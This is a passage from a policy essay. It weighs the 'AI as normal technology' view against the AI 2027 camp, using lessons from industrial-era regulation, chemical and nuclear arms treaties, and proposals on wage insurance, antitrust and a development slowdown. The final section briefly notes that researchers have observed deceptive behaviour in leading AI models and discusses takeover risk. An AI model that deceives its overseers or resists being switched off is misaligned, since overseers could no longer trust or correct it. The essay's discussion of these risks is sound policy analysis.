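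That may be right about diffusion, but the buffer also protected people from mistakes. Shipyards built steamboats one at a time, so a bad boiler design killed a few dozen people before anyone else copied it. A flaw in a popular chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of people at once. The company can also correct it for everyone at once, which no boilermaker could do, so losing the buffer matters most for harms that are hard to notice or undo.

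If modern governments responded five times as fast as those in the table of laws, the delay between an evident harm and a forceful law would be roughly seven to ten years. That delay would be tolerable if AI takes several decades to transform the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but far too long if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and his colleagues expect. Better government would make a slow transition safer, but it isn't evidence that the transition will be slow.

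### What slowness buys

The main benefit of slow change for nineteenth-century governments was that they could try again when a law failed. Their first laws on mills, towns and steamboats all failed, usually because nobody had the duty or the incentive to enforce them. The 1838 steamboat law had boat owners pay their own inspectors, and Congress took 14 years to change this, during which well over a thousand people died. The correction was still relevant in 1852 because steamboats were much the same machines as in 1838. If AI changes greatly every year or two, a corrected law may apply to systems that nobody uses any more.

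Gradual spread also gives researchers time to find out what is going wrong, as the Franklin Institute did. It doesn't protect the people who live through the delay or make anyone act. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought the shock of individual disasters, often "at one's doorstep", moved legislators more than any calculation of risk. A harm that arrives gradually produces no such shock. The handloom weavers' pay fell for decades. Parliament held inquiries but never gave them the minimum wage they asked for.

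## Should policy be relaxed if AI is normal in this sense?

A government that expects AI to spread slowly might decide to wait. Tawil describes people who hold the normal-technology view as favouring a "wait and see" approach, with better data and some improvements to social programmes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to do much more, including protecting the free press, strengthening social safety nets, requiring transparency from AI developers and hiring people who understand AI. They also suggest taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts.

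"AI as Normal Technology", the original essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets its priorities by ranking the risks. If AI is normal, the essay argues, systemic risks such as inequality and concentrated power are "far more important" than catastrophic ones such as an AI takeover, though "unlikely to be existential". Systemic harm requires only that people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, which many already do.

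A takeover would be worse than inequality, so how we rank the two risks depends on how likely each is. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. Their example of such a risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement today can settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is more like the asteroid, since research might show that the true risk is zero.

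Uncertainty about the risk is a good argument for research but a weak one for giving the risk low priority, because a risk that might be zero might also be large. Astronomers were right to take the asteroid YR4 very seriously while their best estimate of the chance of impact was 2%.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

For Narayanan and Kapoor, resilience mostly means protecting the places where an attack would do damage. A chatbot asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish advertising from fraud, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the fraud. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They would also help schools, hospitals and power companies use AI to find flaws in their own systems, and reward outside experts who find more. Most of these measures would also work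 against an attacker who had no AI.

Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI. A government might license developers, restrict exports of advanced chips or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor have three main objections:

- It would be very hard to enforce. The methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive.
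- It creates single points of failure. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw exposes them all, as Windows computers were all open to the same worms in the 2000s. A theft or a cheaper training method could also end the protection overnight.
- It reduces competition, which worsens the concentration of power that they rank among the most important risks.

A recent US government order illustrates the second objection. Weyl, Evans and White report in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that in 2026 the government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company disabled both models for every customer. Any hospital using them to look for security flaws would have lost access too.

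In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a policy "extraordinary" if it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who are not responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the case for it needs to be. They don't reject every restriction. They call chip export controls modest and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

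Plenty of ordinary technologies face strict rules before anyone has been hurt. Lawfare gives the example of aviation, where the American regulator has to approve a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an aircraft has one main use, while a language model has thousands, and no regulator can test them all. That is a reasonable doubt about whether approval would work well for AI, but it has little to do with whether AI is normal.

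Resilience is hard to put into practice because it requires legislators, agencies, companies and hospitals all to do their part. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at organising this. Nineteenth-century governments took decades to pass effective safety laws. If governments fail to invest in resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to resort to extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

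### Does the industrial record support the ranking?

In the first century of industry, low pay, child labour and deadly towns did far more damage than any single accident, and no particular machine caused them. Burning coal and oil also led to climate change, a systemic harm that hardly anyone foresaw. A Victorian government that worried mainly about one catastrophic machine would have had the wrong priorities.

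The twentieth century fits the ranking less well. Industrial states fought two world wars and then built nuclear weapons, which could kill a large share of humanity in a day. People controlled these weapons throughout. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their ranking omits the area where industrial technology caused its worst catastrophes. It may be right about civilian AI, but a government can't use it as a complete list of priorities.

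Systemic harms can also lead to catastrophic ones. Anger at industrial working conditions helped cause the Russian Revolution, though the First World War contributed at least as much, and millions died in the civil war that followed. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a similar risk from AI, which she calls accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken economies and governments until they can no longer cope. Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this concern, but say that her account relies more than theirs does on attackers such as hackers. They are more worried about the current path of capitalism, and doubt that it threatens humanity's survival. Past crises are weak evidence about who is right, because nobody would be here to discuss the question if humanity hadn't survived all of them.

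### Poison gas and nuclear weapons

Governments have sometimes made exceptional rules for the products of industry. After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war. Governments could still make and store them, and the Protocol included no inspections or penalties. Many governments reserved the right to use gas against an enemy who used it first.

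The Protocol mostly failed when the victim couldn't retaliate. Italy had ratified it but dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with it at Halabja in 1988, and other governments did little in response. But European armies, which had large stocks of gas, did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the Protocol does. Governments did not agree until 1993 to ban the possession of chemical weapons and to let inspectors into civilian chemical plants.

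The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went further. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. All other members promised not to acquire any and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promised them help with nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because some countries never wanted the bomb and others relied on American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The five original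 nuclear powers have greatly cut their combined stocks since the 1980s, but none has disarmed.

Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise that enforcement has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it worked as well as it did because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make. (Plutonium can be used instead, but it is also hard to produce.) They see no such physical bottleneck for AI.

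These treaties show that technologies can need exceptional rules even when they spread in the usual way and people control them. But the rules applied to particular uses. Governments banned gas warfare without first deciding that chemistry was abnormal, and cities still disinfect drinking water with chlorine, the gas that German troops released at Ypres in 1915. Similarly, after Irish republicans set off bombs in British cities, Parliament took a single day in 1883 to pass a law against possessing explosives in suspicious circumstances, but quarries went on using dynamite.

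Governments also did not choose to restrict these uses because they killed the most people. Artillery killed far more soldiers than gas did in the First World War, but no treaty banned it, probably because armies could not imagine fighting without it. A government that wants to restrict a military use of AI should probably try before its generals come to depend on that use.

The nuclear treaty also complicates the idea of regulating only uses. To prevent one use of uranium, inspectors have to monitor civilian plants worldwide. A similar approach to AI would require something comparable to monitor. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose AI chips. Their treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, track chips to verify the limit, and ban research that brings superintelligence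 closer. They believe this would be enough if governments adopted it today, but concede that new methods of developing AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

Kapoor and Narayanan dismiss the comparison between AI and enriched uranium too quickly, because chips are a bottleneck for the largest training runs. But smaller models that anyone can already download are more like chlorine, which is widely available, and inspectors cannot recall the copies.

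### Preparing for a second industrial revolution

People who expect AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but don't expect superintelligence, have obvious historical reasons to prepare for displaced workers, concentrated power and military competition. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also treats job losses and the military use of AI as major uncertainties.

In April 2026, Tawil proposed that researchers test wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and find another at lower pay. If a translator who used to earn $1,000 a week took a job at $700, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay her $150 a week. Research suggests that wage insurance raised the long-term earnings of workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Tawil also wants to test short training courses, but the record of retraining is mixed. The benefits of one important American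 programme faded over time, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical courses seem to work best, but technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

Wage insurance would not have helped the many handloom weavers who stayed in their trade while their pay collapsed. Tawil's proposal for better data might have helped them more. The main American government survey of AI adoption asks firms whether they use AI, but not how much or for what. Tawil wants researchers to track wages as well as hiring in the most affected jobs, which could reveal a decline like the weavers' early enough to act on it.

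Weyl and colleagues look to the Progressive Era for ways to deal with concentrated power. Americans then responded to the monopolies of the late nineteenth century with antitrust enforcement, independent regulators and the direct election of senators. Weyl and colleagues propose paying people whose work developers use to train AI, through organisations like those that collect royalties for musicians. They answer the objection that nobody can price so much data by saying that AI companies already measure how much different sources improve their models. They also want common standards that let AI agents from different companies work together, so that a few large firms can't capture most of the value.

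Narayanan and Kapoor would add open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* agrees that such models help prevent concentration of power, but says they require strong defences against misuse.

These measures would spread money and technology more widely, but they wouldn't replace the bargaining power that miners and soldiers once had. If AI does most of the work, a government could cut payments to citizens without fearing a strike. Voting rights and independent courts would therefore matter even more than they did in the nineteenth century.

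Military competition is the hardest to prepare for. RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, describes national competition in AI as five races, including one for military power and one to manage the risks of AI. Safety can be a national strength, because a country that handles accidents and misuse well keeps more of AI's benefits. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy to prepare the United States for several possible futures by developing technology to verify international agreements, reforming the security agencies and writing emergency plans. RAND designed the strategy with superintelligence in mind, but armies could also use the verification technology to check compliance with a limit on ordinary military AI.

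The 1925 and 1968 treaties suggest starting by restricting a narrow use of AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Geneva Protocol, this agreement doesn't provide for inspections, but it is a good place to begin.

### Where the two camps agree

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* on many policies, most of which the two teams set out in a joint essay in Asterisk.

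| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* team |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | For | For |
| More technical expertise in government | For | For |
| Keeping today's AI from controlling critical systems on its own | For | For, though they might accept it once developers can rigorously show that a system is safe |
| Spreading AI through the economy | For | For |
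| Watching for rapid, secret advances in AI research | For | For |
| Alignment research | For, as one defence among several | For, and essential before strong AGI because they expect other controls to fail |
| Limits on who can develop or hold the most powerful AI | Mostly against | For an agreement between the United States and China |

The case for expertise in government doesn't depend on either camp's forecast. LawAI, a research group, argues that governments should build the capacity to respond to many different outcomes, because AI on the scale of the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do. Alexander and his colleagues made a similar argument about preparing early for distant crises.

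The two camps disagree most clearly about whether to slow AI down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends, but does not predict, that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let both countries make sure their systems are safe without fearing that the other will race ahead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force AI companies to be more transparent and would spread power across more companies and countries.

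Narayanan and Kapoor also want transparency and less concentrated power. In 2025 they assumed that defending against superintelligence would require central control and concentrated power, but the plan is at least meant to limit the concentration of power. It would still be extraordinary by their standards, because it would restrict researchers who have harmed nobody in order to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Whether that is justified depends largely on how likely superintelligence is, and we can't infer that from the history of industry.

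### Losing control and stopping development

The objection from the industrial revolution doesn't show that AI will escape human control. The suffering of mill children is evidence about what people do with machines, and steam engines never deceived inspectors or resisted being switched off. Researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading AI models, and evidence of that kind is a better basis for fears of a takeover.

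It doesn't show that development should stop, either. If Crafts is right about wages and population, most British workers in 1820 would have been considerably poorer without industrialisation. A ban on machinery would have protected the weavers at a high cost to almost everyone else.

People who want to slow AI down mostly want this because they expect superintelligence, and many of them don't want to stop AI development permanently. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", and that avoiding the risks is necessary to enjoy the benefits. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander supports working for a global pause but opposes the idea that careful companies must stop on their own while others continue. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments towards a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed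 AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examines.

Someone persuaded only by the comparison to the industrial revolution has reason to ask for something more modest. Most factory reformers of the 1830s wanted a ten-hour day rather than an end to factories. Parliament granted the ten-hour day to women and teenagers in 1847, and the mills kept running.
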